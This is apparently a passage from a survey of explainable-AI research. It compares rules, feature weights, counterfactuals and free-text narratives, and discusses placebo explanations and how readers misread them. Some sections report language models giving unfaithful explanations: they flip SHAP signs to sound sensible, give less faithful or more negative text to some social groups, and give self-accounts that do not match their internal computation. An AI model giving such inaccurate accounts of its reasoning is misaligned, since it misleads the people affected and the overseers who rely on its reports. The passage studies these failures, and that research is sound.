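The rules were harder to remember. On wine, people with rules got 74.8% of predictions right when they could see the tree and 63.9% when they couldn't. People with weights did about equally well either way. When the task was to change the output for mushrooms, rules and weights did not differ significantly.

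The researchers suggest two reasons why rules did well on mushrooms. The tree for mushrooms was slightly smaller than the one for wine, and the relationships between the features and the output were less linear, which suits a tree. The ranking of the two forms depended on the dataset, the task and whether people could see the explanation.

### How people used the rules and weights

The lender's model helps show why form can matter even when the content is the same. It can be written as a points system that gives two points for steady income, one for low debt and one for a clean record, and approves applicants with three points or more. Both this system and the decision tree that checks income, then debt, then the repayment record give the right decision in all eight cases. In Larkin and Simon's terms, the two are informationally equivalent, but some inferences are easier from one than from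 the other.

Suppose the refused applicant wants to change the decision. The points system shows her that she has two points and needs one more, which she could get with either low debt or a clean repayment record. With the tree, she has to follow her path to the refusal and then look for a branch that leads to approval. She would get the loan if she changed her repayment record, which the tree checks last, but not if she changed only her income, which it checks first.

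Participants in a preliminary study of 24 students used both of these shortcuts with trees. Some moved the feature at the top of the tree across its threshold because that was simple and easy to remember. Others changed the feature at the bottom, where the neighboring branch usually had the opposite label. With weights, some students did rough arithmetic, multiplying the larger weights by the feature values and ignoring the smaller weights. Others relied on an impression of which features were high and which way they usually pushed the prediction. With either form, some repeated a change they had made in an earlier case.

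To estimate how the 340 participants had reasoned, the researchers built a computer simulation of a person with limited memory, which they call CoXAM. It chooses the strategy with the highest value, where

value = chance of a correct answer − γ × time taken

and γ is the cost of time, adjusted to fit each participant.

In the simulation, the best way to predict outputs from weights depended on the dataset. On wine, impressions were right 73.3% of the time and rough arithmetic only 48.1%. On mushrooms, arithmetic was better, at 62.7% against 52.8%. The researchers attribute this to the size of the numbers in the wine data, which made mental arithmetic harder. People could follow a tree quickly while it was in view, but from memory they had to recall the right features and thresholds in the right order. When people with rules had to change the output, they used the fastest but least accurate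 strategy, repeating an earlier change, in an estimated 43% of simulated cases.

These percentages are estimates from a fitted simulation, and nobody observed which strategy the 340 participants used in each case. Across the experimental conditions, the simulation's accuracy correlated with the participants' accuracy at 0.91 for predicting outputs and 0.72 for changing them. The simulation therefore fits the averages reasonably well, especially for prediction, but a different mix of strategies might fit them too.

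### Whether equal agreement means equal content

The two explanations in *Rules or Weights?*, a decision tree and a linear model, each agreed with the network in 90% of cases. They could still differ in content, because they could be wrong about different cases. If their errors never overlapped, they would disagree with each other in 20% of cases.

The lender's two equally accurate surrogates, "approve anyone with steady income" and "approve anyone with steady income and low debt", show how this could affect the counterfactual task. Suppose participants must change one feature of the ideal applicant, whom the lender approves, to get a refusal. Those given the first surrogate would change income, and the lender would refuse. Those given the second could just as reasonably change debt, and the lender would still approve. They will therefore sometimes fail even though they followed the surrogate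 correctly.

Something like this probably happened with the wines. In the simulation, people succeeded more often when they moved a feature well past the point where, according to the explanation, the output would change. The researchers infer that the boundaries in the explanations differed substantially from the network's, and they say that the rules for wine didn't represent its decision threshold properly. The gap between 26.8% and 43.6% could therefore be due as much to a misleading tree as to the difficulty of reasoning with trees.

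The prediction task is a fairer test of form because anyone who followed either explanation exactly would have been right 90% of the time. On mushrooms, people with rules fell about 11 percentage points short of that, and people with weights fell 24 points short. Most of that difference probably comes from the form, even though the mushroom tree was a little smaller than the one for wine.

For the other task, the researchers could have calculated how often someone who followed each explanation perfectly would have changed the output. This applies the idea of the ideal-user benchmark and would have shown how much of the gap was due to the readers. Another solution is to explain a model that converts into both forms without loss, as the lender's model converts into a tree and a points system, so that both groups have exactly the same information. But only fairly simple models have short versions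 in both forms.

### Three forms, each as text and as a graph

Feature scores usually appear as charts, while rules and counterfactuals usually appear as text, so comparing them in their usual formats changes both the form and the display. Delaunay (2024), in *Explainability for Machine Learning Models*, separated the two by presenting each of the three forms both as a graph and as bulleted text. The study used two models, one that predicted a person's risk of obesity and one that predicted a defendant's risk of reoffending. It divided 280 participants into 14 groups of 20, and one group for each model got no explanation.

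Each participant made four predictions, saw the model's prediction and the explanation, and selected the features they thought the model had used. They could then change their own prediction. Delaunay measured understanding by comparing the selected features with those in the explanation:

- precision = the share of the selected features that the explanation mentions
- recall = the share of the features in the explanation that the participant selected

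The form strongly affected precision for both models (p < .001), but rendering did not significantly affect it. For obesity, the median precision was about 0.9 with rules, above 0.5 with feature scores, and 0.3 with counterfactuals, which was about the same as with no explanation. Delaunay concludes that rules are the most effective form for conveying how a model works.

This measure favors forms that include more features. In one example from the study, the feature scores included five of the 15 features in the obesity data, the rule included three and the counterfactual included two. Someone who selected features at random would have an average precision of 1/3 with the feature scores, 1/5 with the rule and 2/15 with the counterfactual. This makes the result for rules more impressive, since people with rules had the highest precision even though the rule included fewer features than the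 feature scores did.

The low result for counterfactuals means much less. The counterfactual in the example changes family history and physical activity, but that doesn't imply that the model ignored the other features. A participant who also selects diet may have understood the explanation and still lose precision. Delaunay recognizes this problem and suggests that a task about what would happen if certain features changed might suit counterfactuals better.

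The measure also tests only whether people can pick out what the explanation mentions, not whether they can predict the model's next output. An unfaithful explanation could get the same precision as a faithful one.

The effects of rendering were less consistent. In the obesity task, people with feature scores or rules had higher recall with text, while people with counterfactuals had higher recall with graphs. Graphs also increased people's confidence in their predictions more than text did. Neither result appeared in the reoffending task. Delaunay's analysis includes 108 significance tests. Nine reached the 5% level, and about five would be expected to do so by chance. The effect of form on precision is much too strong to be due to chance, but the effects of rendering could be, so they need to be tested again with more than 20 people in each group.

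Delaunay found no correlation between how well people said they understood and how well they did, measured by either precision or recall.

### Comparisons that change form and content together

Most other comparisons are less conclusive. In 2021, Jasper van der Waa and colleagues compared rules with examples as explanations of advice to people with diabetes. According to Delaunay, people given rules understood more but trusted the system less than people given examples. This might be because of how people respond to rules, or because the rules gave them more information, since a rule usually covers more cases than an example.

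When an explanation doesn't help, it can be similarly hard to tell whether its content or its form is at fault. Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested in 2020 whether various explanations improved people's ability to predict a model's output. As Bin Rawshan and colleagues note, Hase and Bansal suggested that the unsuccessful explanations were of poor quality or that participants couldn't remember all the cases, but didn't test either idea. Poor quality is a problem with the content, while difficulty remembering the cases may be a problem with the form, and the two need different remedies.

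Explanations of the same form can differ in content from case to case. A participant in the loan study *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* complained that "some rules had more information than others", which made the decisions harder. An average result for rules in such a study covers both informative and uninformative rules, and a different set of rules might well produce a different average.

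The choice of measure can also determine which form appears better. *Features of Explainability* (2022) compared counterfactual with causal explanations among 127 volunteers, who had to predict the decisions of a simple AI system. People predicted more accurately with counterfactuals than with descriptions that contained no explanation, but no more accurately than with causal explanations. They nevertheless found counterfactuals more satisfying than causal explanations and trusted them more.

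It is not surprising, then, that earlier comparisons of rules and weights conflict. *Rules or Weights?* cites one study in which rules helped people predict a model's output more precisely and with less effort, and a broader one in which weights from LIME improved simulatability more. A third, large study favored decision trees over logistic regression, a common kind of linear model. When the task was to change a model's output, one study found no clear advantage for either form and another found that weights helped. *Rules or Weights?* concludes that neither form is always better, and its own experiment supports this.

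The choice of form can still matter. Rules gave people a sizable advantage with mushrooms, and weights were easier to remember with wine. But each result applies to a particular task and dataset, and it is evidence about form only if the experimenter has ruled out differences in content. Of the comparisons between forms described here, the prediction task in *Rules or Weights?* comes closest to ruling them out, because a careful reader could have reached the same 90% with either explanation.

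## Empty explanations and readers who infer too much

In the QCancer experiment, people rated their own understanding above the middle of the scale, although most groups did no better than chance when tested. Ratings like these can miss when an explanation has the right form but no useful content, or when readers draw conclusions that a faithful explanation doesn't support.

### Reasons without content

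Suppose the lender refuses an applicant with steady income, high debt and a flawed repayment record, and tells her, "We refused your application because it did not meet our model's criteria." The sentence has the form of a reason, but it would be true of any of the 128 models that refuse her, so she learns nothing beyond the refusal. Researchers call such an explanation placebic, after the placebo, a pill with no active ingredient.

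Other forms of explanation can be just as empty. The rule "if income is steady, debt is high and the record is flawed, the model refuses" covers only her own case and leaves the same 128 models possible, yet it has the maximum precision of 1. Whether an explanation is empty also depends on the reader. Someone who assumes that merits never count against anyone learns nothing even from the shorter rule about high debt and a flawed record.

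The idea comes from an experiment at a university copying machine. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), an experimenter asked each of 120 people who were about to make copies for permission to go first. The favor counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more. The table shows how many people agreed.

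| Request | Small favor | Large favor |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 60% | 24% |
| Empty reason: "because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| Real reason: "because I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

For small favors, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. For large favors, the empty reason worked no better than no reason, while the real reason seemed to help, though that effect fell just short of statistical significance. Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a familiar script, agreeing to a favor when they are given a reason, until the request requires enough effort to make them think about the reason.

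This result is weaker than its reputation suggests. The small-favor groups had only 15 or 16 people each. Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculates that the empty reason's 33-point advantage has a standard error of 14 points. The evidence that the effect depends on the size of the favor is even weaker, with an estimated difference of 33 points and a standard error of 19. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, ran three studies at copying machines with different wordings. People agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they were paying attention to content. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

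### Placebos in AI explanations

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) moved the experiment to a mock nutrition app. Thirty participants planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten participants got no explanations, ten got real ones, and ten got empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

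On a scale from 1 to 5, the median answers to questions about trust were mostly 3 without explanations and 4 with either real or empty ones. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, but four people in each of the other groups did. With only ten people per group, that difference could easily be due to chance. The empty explanations also had some content, since one included a promise that anyone who followed the recommendation would get the best result. The real explanations included the same promise and added little about how the app worked, except that it used personal details to calculate calories and nutritional values. The two kinds may therefore have produced similar trust partly because their content was similar.

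Two newer studies used a sharper contrast and also tested what people had learned. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), people practiced chess puzzles with an AI assistant that recommended a move after each mistake. One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also got an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got an informative one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Everyone then solved up to five test puzzles without help. A puzzle's score was

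score = 1 / √(number of moves × number of seconds)

so a perfect two-move solution in 30 seconds scored 0.129. Of the 108 people who started, 70 remained in the test results after the researchers removed unfinished, very slow and error-filled attempts.

In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 participants, 63 in each group, tried to choose the best ages for hypothetical people to start claiming Social Security, the US public pension. All of them saw the correct ages after each of ten practice scenarios. The empty explanations repeated that claiming at these ages would pay the most. The informative ones gave a reason that applied to other cases, for example that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Participants then completed ten test scenarios without explanations.

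| | No explanation | Empty | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, practice score (higher is better) | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| Chess, test score | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |
| Social Security, practice error in years (lower is better) | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Social Security, test error in years | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

In both tests, people did significantly better after informative explanations than after empty ones. During practice, the chess players with empty explanations had done significantly better than those without explanations, but their average score fell by 21% once the assistant was gone.

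The satisfaction ratings showed none of this. The chess groups didn't differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice or the assistant, or in how helpful they found the explanations. These groups were small, so the result doesn't establish that they were equally satisfied. The Social Security study provides better evidence of equal satisfaction, since ratings of the assistant after empty and informative explanations were equivalent to within half a point on a seven-point scale (p = .048). However, only one of the three statements behind that rating was about the assistant's explanations, and the other two were about enjoying the assistant. On statements about whether the explanations had helped, the informative ones scored somewhat higher, but the researchers could establish neither a difference nor an equivalence. More specific questions might therefore detect some of what general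 satisfaction ratings miss.

Neither study found that empty explanations pleased people more than no explanation. In the chess study, the rest of the screen blurred whenever an explanation appeared, which the researchers suspect annoyed people. It is still uncertain whether empty explanations make people happier, but general satisfaction is clearly a poor way to distinguish empty explanations from informative ones.

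The researchers wrote all these explanations themselves to teach people a task, so the results show what useful content can do for a learner. They don't measure the quality of SHAP or any other explanation method.

### What a placebo control adds

If people with explanations do better than people without them, the content may have helped, or the mere presence of an explanation may have made people more attentive or more trusting. A placebo group separates these effects:

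real − none = (real − placebo) + (placebo − none)

The first bracket is the effect of the content, and the second is the effect of receiving an explanation at all. Eiband and colleagues recommend a placebo baseline for this reason.

In the Social Security test, informative explanations reduced the error by 0.35 years compared with no explanation. Their content reduced it by 0.53 years, but the presence of an explanation increased it by 0.18 years. In the chess test, the net gain was 0.019, with a gain of 0.027 from the content and a loss of 0.008 from the presence of an explanation.

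In both studies, informative explanations had a statistically significant advantage over the placebo but not over no explanation. In the Social Security study, however, the group with informative explanations earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy than either of the other groups. A study needs both a placebo group and a no-explanation group, because a researcher who used only the placebo for comparison could mistake the harm from a distracting placebo for a benefit of the informative explanation.

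The placebo should also match the real explanation in form and rendering, since otherwise the difference between their effects reflects more than content. For heat maps, researchers can highlight random words, as in the fake hotel review experiment, where random highlights helped nearly as much as real ones. For text, *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used explanations written for a different case, which match the real ones in length and style. Its readers, two language models, judged forecasts of a household's electricity use. Their accuracy was 45.0% without an explanation, 45.8% with one from a different case and 47.9% with the right one, while their confidence rose when they were given any explanation, whatever its content. Human readers might respond differently.

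A borrowed explanation can be false for the case at hand. If the lender wrongly told the refused applicant that her income was unsteady, she would notice and might trust the lender less than if it had told her nothing. *Beyond Satisfaction* treats false explanations as a separate category that is unsuitable as a baseline.

### Explicated and unspecified information

Readers can also draw false conclusions from an explanation that is both faithful and informative. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, distinguish explicated information, which an explanation conveys, from unspecified information, which is relevant but can't be inferred from it. The loan model lets us define these terms more exactly. A claim is explicated if it is true in all the models consistent with the explanation or false in all of them, and unspecified otherwise.

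The researchers showed 200 people in the UK explanations of models that predict a person's risk of disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). Most of the participants had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Half the participants saw explanations of a decision tree and the other half saw explanations of a logistic regression. Both models can be read directly and the explanations were exact, so any misreading was due to the reader or the presentation, not to unfaithful explanations.

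Each participant saw four explanations, each about a different disease and patient:

- Model architecture: the tree itself, or the regression equation with a table of its coefficients.
- Decision surface: a plot of how one patient's prediction changes as two features vary.
- Counterfactual: a sentence giving the smallest change that would alter one patient's prediction.
- Feature importance: a bar chart of how much each feature matters to the model overall.

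For each explanation, participants judged one claim about explicated information and one about unspecified information. They could answer "true", "false" or "cannot infer", and "cannot infer" was always the correct answer for claims about unspecified information.

| Explanation | Right about explicated information | Right about unspecified information |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
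| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Model architecture | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures follow from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, so for three of the four explanations people did worse than chance at recognizing what they couldn't know. This may partly be because participants were reluctant to choose "cannot infer". They chose it fewer than two times in eight, although it was the correct answer four times.

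Xuan and colleagues conclude that people most often misread the explanations they understood best. The fairest comparison is between the decision surface and the counterfactual, because both were tested with the same claim, that BMI and glucose were the most influential factors in the patient's result. Neither explanation specified whether this was true. People understood the decision surface much better than the counterfactual, but with the decision surface they were significantly more likely to accept or reject the claim when they should have done neither.

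The pattern is less convincing across all four explanations. People understood the model architecture worst, yet they misread it more than the counterfactual. Individuals who better understood what the explanations stated also didn't do significantly worse on what was left unspecified, so the study doesn't show that understanding an explanation causes people to misread it. The two best-understood explanations were also graphics, while the counterfactual was a sentence. The researchers deliberately showed each explanation in its usual display, which makes the results more realistic but leaves open whether form or rendering caused the differences.

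Confidence was a poor guide to what people didn't know. On a scale from 0 to 100, it averaged 72.4 for explicated information and 66.7 for unspecified information, a small drop considering how much less accurate the answers were. People who were right about explicated information were more confident than those who were wrong, but for unspecified information the people who were wrong were more confident, significantly so for feature importance and model architecture. Participants also rated the decision surface and feature importance as the easiest to understand, so asking people for their opinions would have favored two explanations that they often misread.

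### Taking a counterfactual for a ranking

Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant, "The model would have approved you if your debt had been low and everything else unchanged," and she concludes that debt matters most. In the lender's model, a clean repayment record would also have led to approval, and both features have the same Shapley score. Across all applicants, income matters most, because changing it alters the decision in six of the eight cases, while changing either debt or the repayment record alone does so in only two.

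She can't learn any of this from the counterfactual. It leaves 64 possible models, and just 16 of them have debt as the only single change that would get her the loan. The claim that debt matters most to her refusal is therefore unspecified in the researchers' sense.

If the flaw in her record is a clerical error, she could get the loan by having it corrected, but because of the mistake she may spend years paying off her debt instead. She may also advise her brother, whose income is unsteady, to clear his debt, which would not get him a loan.

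Such readings seem to be common. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about an AI model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Seven wrongly took the features in a counterfactual to be the most important ones. Four of the nine also misread negative feature scores as advice about how to change the feature, much as 91% of participants did with the SHAP charts of house prices. All nine could use each explanation for its intended purpose. Participants made mistakes when they wanted to know something else and relied on an assumption about how the explanation worked.

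People usually mention the most important thing first, so if a bank employee brought up only the applicant's debt, she could reasonably assume that it was the main problem. A program that searches for the smallest change doesn't follow that convention, and it may have listed debt only because it tried debt first. On the German credit data, counterfactual-based scores agreed only weakly with those from LIME or SHAP, which showed that the inference is unreliable in larger models too.

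### Disclaimers and complementary explanations

The obvious remedy is to tell readers what they can't conclude. The lender could add, "This does not mean that debt matters more than your income or repayment record." The explanation cards that combine a counterfactual with its conditions work similarly.

Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, object that nobody could list everything an explanation leaves out. The loan example supports this. The counterfactual leaves 64 possible models, and each claim about the lender's model is true in some subset of them. That makes 2^64 possible claims, of which the counterfactual settles only the one true in every model and the one true in none. A disclaimer has to focus on the few mistakes readers are likely to make, and finding those takes testing.

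The 2025 paper instead proposes complementary explanations, pairs in which each explanation corrects the likely misreadings of the other. The second explanation should add something new, may be more general or more detailed, should repeat little, and should share enough context with the first for readers to connect them. The paper measures the gain from adding explanation Y to explanation X as

IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

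where H(Y) is the amount of intelligible information in Y and I(X; Y) is the amount that the two share. The paper's main example pairs a counterfactual with local feature scores.

The scores and the counterfactual work well together for the refused applicant. With an ideal applicant as the baseline, her scores are 0 for income and −1/2 each for debt and repayment record. The equal scores correct the idea that debt matters more than the record, and the counterfactual shows that one improvement would be enough, which the scores alone do not. The counterfactual alone fits 64 models, the scores alone fit 32, and both together fit 16. In all 16, either low debt or a clean record would get her the loan.

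The pair also creates a new risk, because each added explanation leaves some information of its own unspecified. The applicant may take the score of 0 to mean that the lender ignores income, when it means only that her income is as good as the ideal applicant's.

The paper chooses pairs of explanations by their form, and rejects pairing decision rules with counterfactuals as largely redundant. But whether the two are redundant depends on their content. The rule "if income is steady and debt is low, the model approves" already contains the applicant's counterfactual, whereas the rule that high debt and a flawed record lead to refusal has only the refusal in common with that counterfactual.

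The 2025 paper didn't test complementary explanations on users, and the nine interviews give reason to doubt that pairing is enough. After explaining their answers, the participants saw a counterfactual, feature scores and curves side by side. The curves showed how one applicant's result would change with each feature. Together, the three explanations could answer every question the interviewers asked, but participants tended to rely on a favorite and either use the others as confirmation or ignore them. One participant wrongly inferred from a curve that the applicant's number of loans had helped, and took it as further proof that the counterfactual didn't mention that feature. A chatbot that answered questions with additional explanations also often didn't correct the original misreadings.

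Explanation Navigator, the researchers' revised chatbot, combines the two remedies. When someone asks for information that the current explanation doesn't contain, the chatbot says so and explains why before showing an explanation that does. If the refused applicant asked which feature mattered most, such a chatbot would tell her that the counterfactual changes only debt, so it doesn't show whether debt mattered more than her record. It would then show her the scores. The design draws on research showing that people correct misconceptions more readily when they learn both why a belief is wrong and what to believe instead.

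In an online study with 316 participants, Explanation Navigator significantly improved people's ability to recognize unsupported conclusions drawn from feature scores and from the curves. This is the best evidence so far that the problem can be reduced. The study didn't include counterfactuals, and its results support the combination of the two remedies more than either one alone.

### Testing for wrong conclusions

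The usual measures of faithfulness can't detect either failure. The rule that merely repeats the applicant's details has perfect precision, and the counterfactual about debt is valid at the smallest possible distance, however badly she misreads it. Tests of understanding can miss the second failure too if they ask only about explicated information. After reading the counterfactual, the applicant might face three questions:

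| Question | Supported answer | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Would low debt alone have got you the loan? | yes | yes |
| Would a clean record alone have got you the loan? | can't tell | no |
| Does debt matter most? | can't tell | yes |

A test with only the first question would give her full marks. Adding the second without a "can't tell" option would reveal her mistake, but it would also give credit to anyone who guessed "yes". Researchers therefore need to offer that option. They also need to report results for the two kinds of question separately, because a person who answered "can't tell" to everything would correctly answer every question about unspecified information without having learned anything.

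The same questions are useful in a placebo group. An empty explanation specifies nothing about the model except its decision, so any definite answer from that group must come from a guess or a prior belief. If the group with real explanations gives more definite answers than the placebo group to questions that its explanation doesn't settle, the explanation is leading people to infer too much.

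## Free text as a form of explanation

No single measure suits free text, because a sentence can contain a score, a rule, an example, a counterfactual or a reason that fits none of those forms. The evaluator has to extract the separate claims and test each one according to its kind, for example by measuring the precision of a rule or the validity of a counterfactual.

The refused applicant has steady income, high debt and a flawed repayment record. The lender might write to her:

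> Your steady income helped your application, but your high debt and flawed repayment record counted equally against it. We refuse everyone with both problems. We would have approved you if your debt had been low, because people with low debt manage their money carefully.

These three sentences contain four claims:

| Claim | Kind | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income helped; debt and record counted equally against her | feature scores | comparison with calculated scores | correct if the baseline is all eight cases |
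| High debt and a flawed record always lead to refusal | rule | precision | 1 |
| Low debt would have led to approval | counterfactual | running the model on case 2 | valid |
| People with low debt manage their money carefully | reason from outside the model | data about borrowers | unknown |

The letter does not state the baseline for the scores. The rule alone narrows the 128 models that refuse her to 64. A reader who knows that the baseline is all eight cases could combine the rule with the scores and the counterfactual to narrow them to 5.

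The claim about careful people rules out none of the 128 models, although it may sound the most like an explanation. Even if data about borrowers supported the claim, the data wouldn't show why the model approves people with low debt.

A single faithfulness score for the whole letter would not show which claim had failed. If the lender had written "We refuse everyone with high debt", the letter would read just as well, but the rule's precision would drop to 3/4, and people with steady income, high debt and a clean record might not bother to apply.

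### Text written from feature scores

Language models can turn a table of SHAP scores into a letter of this kind, which researchers call a narrative. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, test whether the scores survive the translation. A second language model reads the narrative and records each feature's rank, its sign and its value, such as the amount of debt. A program then compares these records with the original table. For ranks, signs or values,

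accuracy = number of correct records / (number of narratives × number of features)

where a value that the narrative doesn't mention counts as correct.

They tested 100 narratives about predictions from five datasets, with four features in each. To leave room for improvement, they started with the worst of four batches written by the language model DeepSeek-V3. Ranks were 90.0% accurate, signs 95.8% and values 99.0%. But each narrative had up to twelve details to get right, and about 30 of the 100 contained at least one error. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the narratives using a list of their errors, the number with errors fell to 6 and then to 3.

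Some versions of the system also used a language model's suggestions to make the text flow better. Rank accuracy fell in those versions on four of the five datasets, apparently because the suggestions changed the content as well as the wording.

Sign errors can be subtle. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) gives an example from a stroke case, where a narrative for a patient listed the top features under a heading about why the model had made a positive prediction. The list included hypertension and gender, which had both pushed the prediction the other way, so the heading alone gave them the wrong sign. A reviewing language model caught the error. The evaluation measures length, reading level, vocabulary and repetition separately from signs, ranks and values, so a readable style can't make up for a wrong sign.

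Language models seem to be fairly good at checking narratives. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) had GPT-4o check 60 narratives written from deliberately scrambled scores, and it flagged all of them. It wrongly flagged only one of 53 correct narratives. It also found that seven of 60 human-written narratives contained mistakes or were too ambiguous to check.

A more worrying result came from reversing the sign of every score before a language model wrote the narrative. Depending on the model, 15% to 31% of the signs in the narratives matched the original table instead of the reversed one. With unaltered tables, only about 0% to 4% of signs were wrong. The models apparently replaced absurd-sounding claims, such as that having failed classes helps a student pass, with more sensible ones.

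That tendency does the most harm when the predictive model really is absurd. If corrupted data had led the lender's model to penalize clean repayment records, the applicant would need to know, but a language model might generate an explanation saying that a clean record helps.

The language models in that experiment date from 2024, but newer work has found a related problem. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five language models explain unfavorable predictions about credit, education and employment. Certain feature values triggered plausible but false statements. These values were more common in some social groups, which therefore received less faithful explanations. Using a more faithful language model removed this difference.

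Apart from differences in faithfulness, the language models also gave some groups less explanation, or described them more negatively, when the prompt disclosed a protected attribute such as sex or race. These groups had a history of discrimination or were associated with worse outcomes by stereotypes. The predictive models hadn't used those attributes. This kind of unfairness can enter when scores are turned into prose, because the tone can vary between applicants in a way that it can't when a program draws everyone's scores as the same kind of bar chart.

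All of these checks compare the narrative with the scores, not with the predictive model. If the scores are wrong, a narrative that matches them perfectly repeats the error. The checks also don't assess added reasons like the one about careful people. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues call these reasons assumptions and tried to assess them by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. Perplexity usually rose when the researchers manually made isolated assumptions less reasonable, but it didn't rise consistently for narratives written from reversed scores. It also measures only plausibility, so a familiar falsehood could still have low perplexity.

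### What readers gain over charts

Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) compared narratives written by GPT-4 with SHAP charts in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*. In their test, 68 lay people answered each question about a credit decision once with a narrative and once with a chart.

| Task | Narrative | Chart |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary of the assessment | 83.8% | 33.8% |
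| Predict the effect of changing two features | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Choose the statement that matches the explanation | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Make the same credit decision as the model | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The advantage in the top two rows is statistically significant. But GPT-4 was instructed to end each narrative with a summary, which is close to giving readers the answer to the summary question. It was also instructed to cover only the most important features, so the groups of answers differ in content as well as form. The prediction task has a further problem, because SHAP scores don't determine what effect changing a feature would have, as the experiments with house prices showed.

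In a separate survey, lay readers judged such narratives convincing in 93.2% of cases. In the paper's sample loan narrative, however, the applicant lives in "their own house", while the table above it lists him as renting.

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) repeated the comparison with a newer language model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Each of 128 participants saw seven visual explanations, including SHAP charts and heat maps, once alone and once with text beside them. On five-point scales, the text raised participants' ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and of their trust in the prediction by 0.26. The gains were largest among participants who used explanation tools least.

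The study didn't test what participants understood, and the text contained information that the pictures lacked. For example, participants who saw a heat map of a circuit board also read that such heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That is a good reason to trust the system, but it doesn't explain the prediction, and a caption under the picture could have conveyed it equally well. *NEURON* (2026), which presents a system for explaining clinical predictions, also leaves open whether the form or the content of the text made the difference. Its narratives scored 0.807 on criteria meant to reflect human judgment, compared with 0.558 for the SHAP scores behind them, but the narratives also drew on retrieved text.

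### A language model's account of its own answer

When a language model explains its own answer, evaluators have no table of scores to check the text against. Researchers found the error in Claude's account of carrying the 1 only by tracing the model's internal computation. A cheaper test changes the input and checks whether the account helps someone predict the new answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defines

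simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

where the accuracy is that of a predictor, usually another language model, on changed versions of the question.

Suppose a language model makes the lender's decisions. A predictor who knows only that the model refused the applicant might expect it to refuse in each of the three cases that differ from hers in one input. This is correct only for the case with unsteady income, so the predictor's accuracy is 1/3. If the model says it refused her because of her high debt, the predictor will expect an approval with low debt and get two cases right, a gain of 1/3. If the model gives her steady income as the reason, the predictor will expect an approval with unsteady income and get all three cases wrong, a gain of −1/3.

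*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that models' explanations of their own answers help predict their behavior. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such benefit when it tested five predictors, ranging from the small model Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, with explanations from two versions of the language model Qwen. Training the Qwen models to explain themselves better helped the weak predictors but hurt the strong ones.

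The two papers may disagree because they studied different tasks. The positive result comes from classifications of structured data, similar to loan applications, while the negative one comes from mistakes and unusual behavior on open-ended prompts. If that is the reason, the explanations help least after a mistake, which is when people usually ask for one and may need it most.

Predictors can also benefit from an explanation that reveals little about the particular model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* gave GPT-5-mini different explanations of how three language models had answered a question about a passage, then asked it to predict each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows the gain in exactly correct predictions across the three models.

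| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Template quoting the sentence with the highest feature score | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Template quoting the word or phrase with the highest score | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| High-scoring evidence in a language model's own wording | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Reason the model wrote after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning the model wrote before answering | 18.4 to 24.0 |

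All five are free text, yet their gains range from zero to 24 points. The fluent rewording did much worse than the rigid template that quoted a whole sentence, perhaps because the rewording left out useful details.

The step-by-step reasoning did best, but most of its benefit seems to come from information about the passage, which would help anyone predict a sensible answer. In a further experiment, the reasoning of one model, Llama, improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Another model's reasoning is a useful control because it separates facts about the task from facts about the model.

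### Asking for the explanation in another form

Researchers can instead ask a language model to explain its answer with a counterfactual, an edited input that should change the answer, and then test whether it does. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models are more faithful by this measure. Prompts that guided the model with a rationale made the explanations more plausible, with smaller edits that agreed better with human reasons, but less faithful, because the edits changed the model's answer less often.

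Researchers can test a list of important words by deleting those words from the text and checking whether the model's classification changes. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) points out that some versions of this test don't limit the number of words listed. A model could then pass by listing every word, because deleting them all leaves nothing to classify, but its explanation would have no content. The same problem would arise if the lender's model named income, debt and repayment record as its reasons for every decision.

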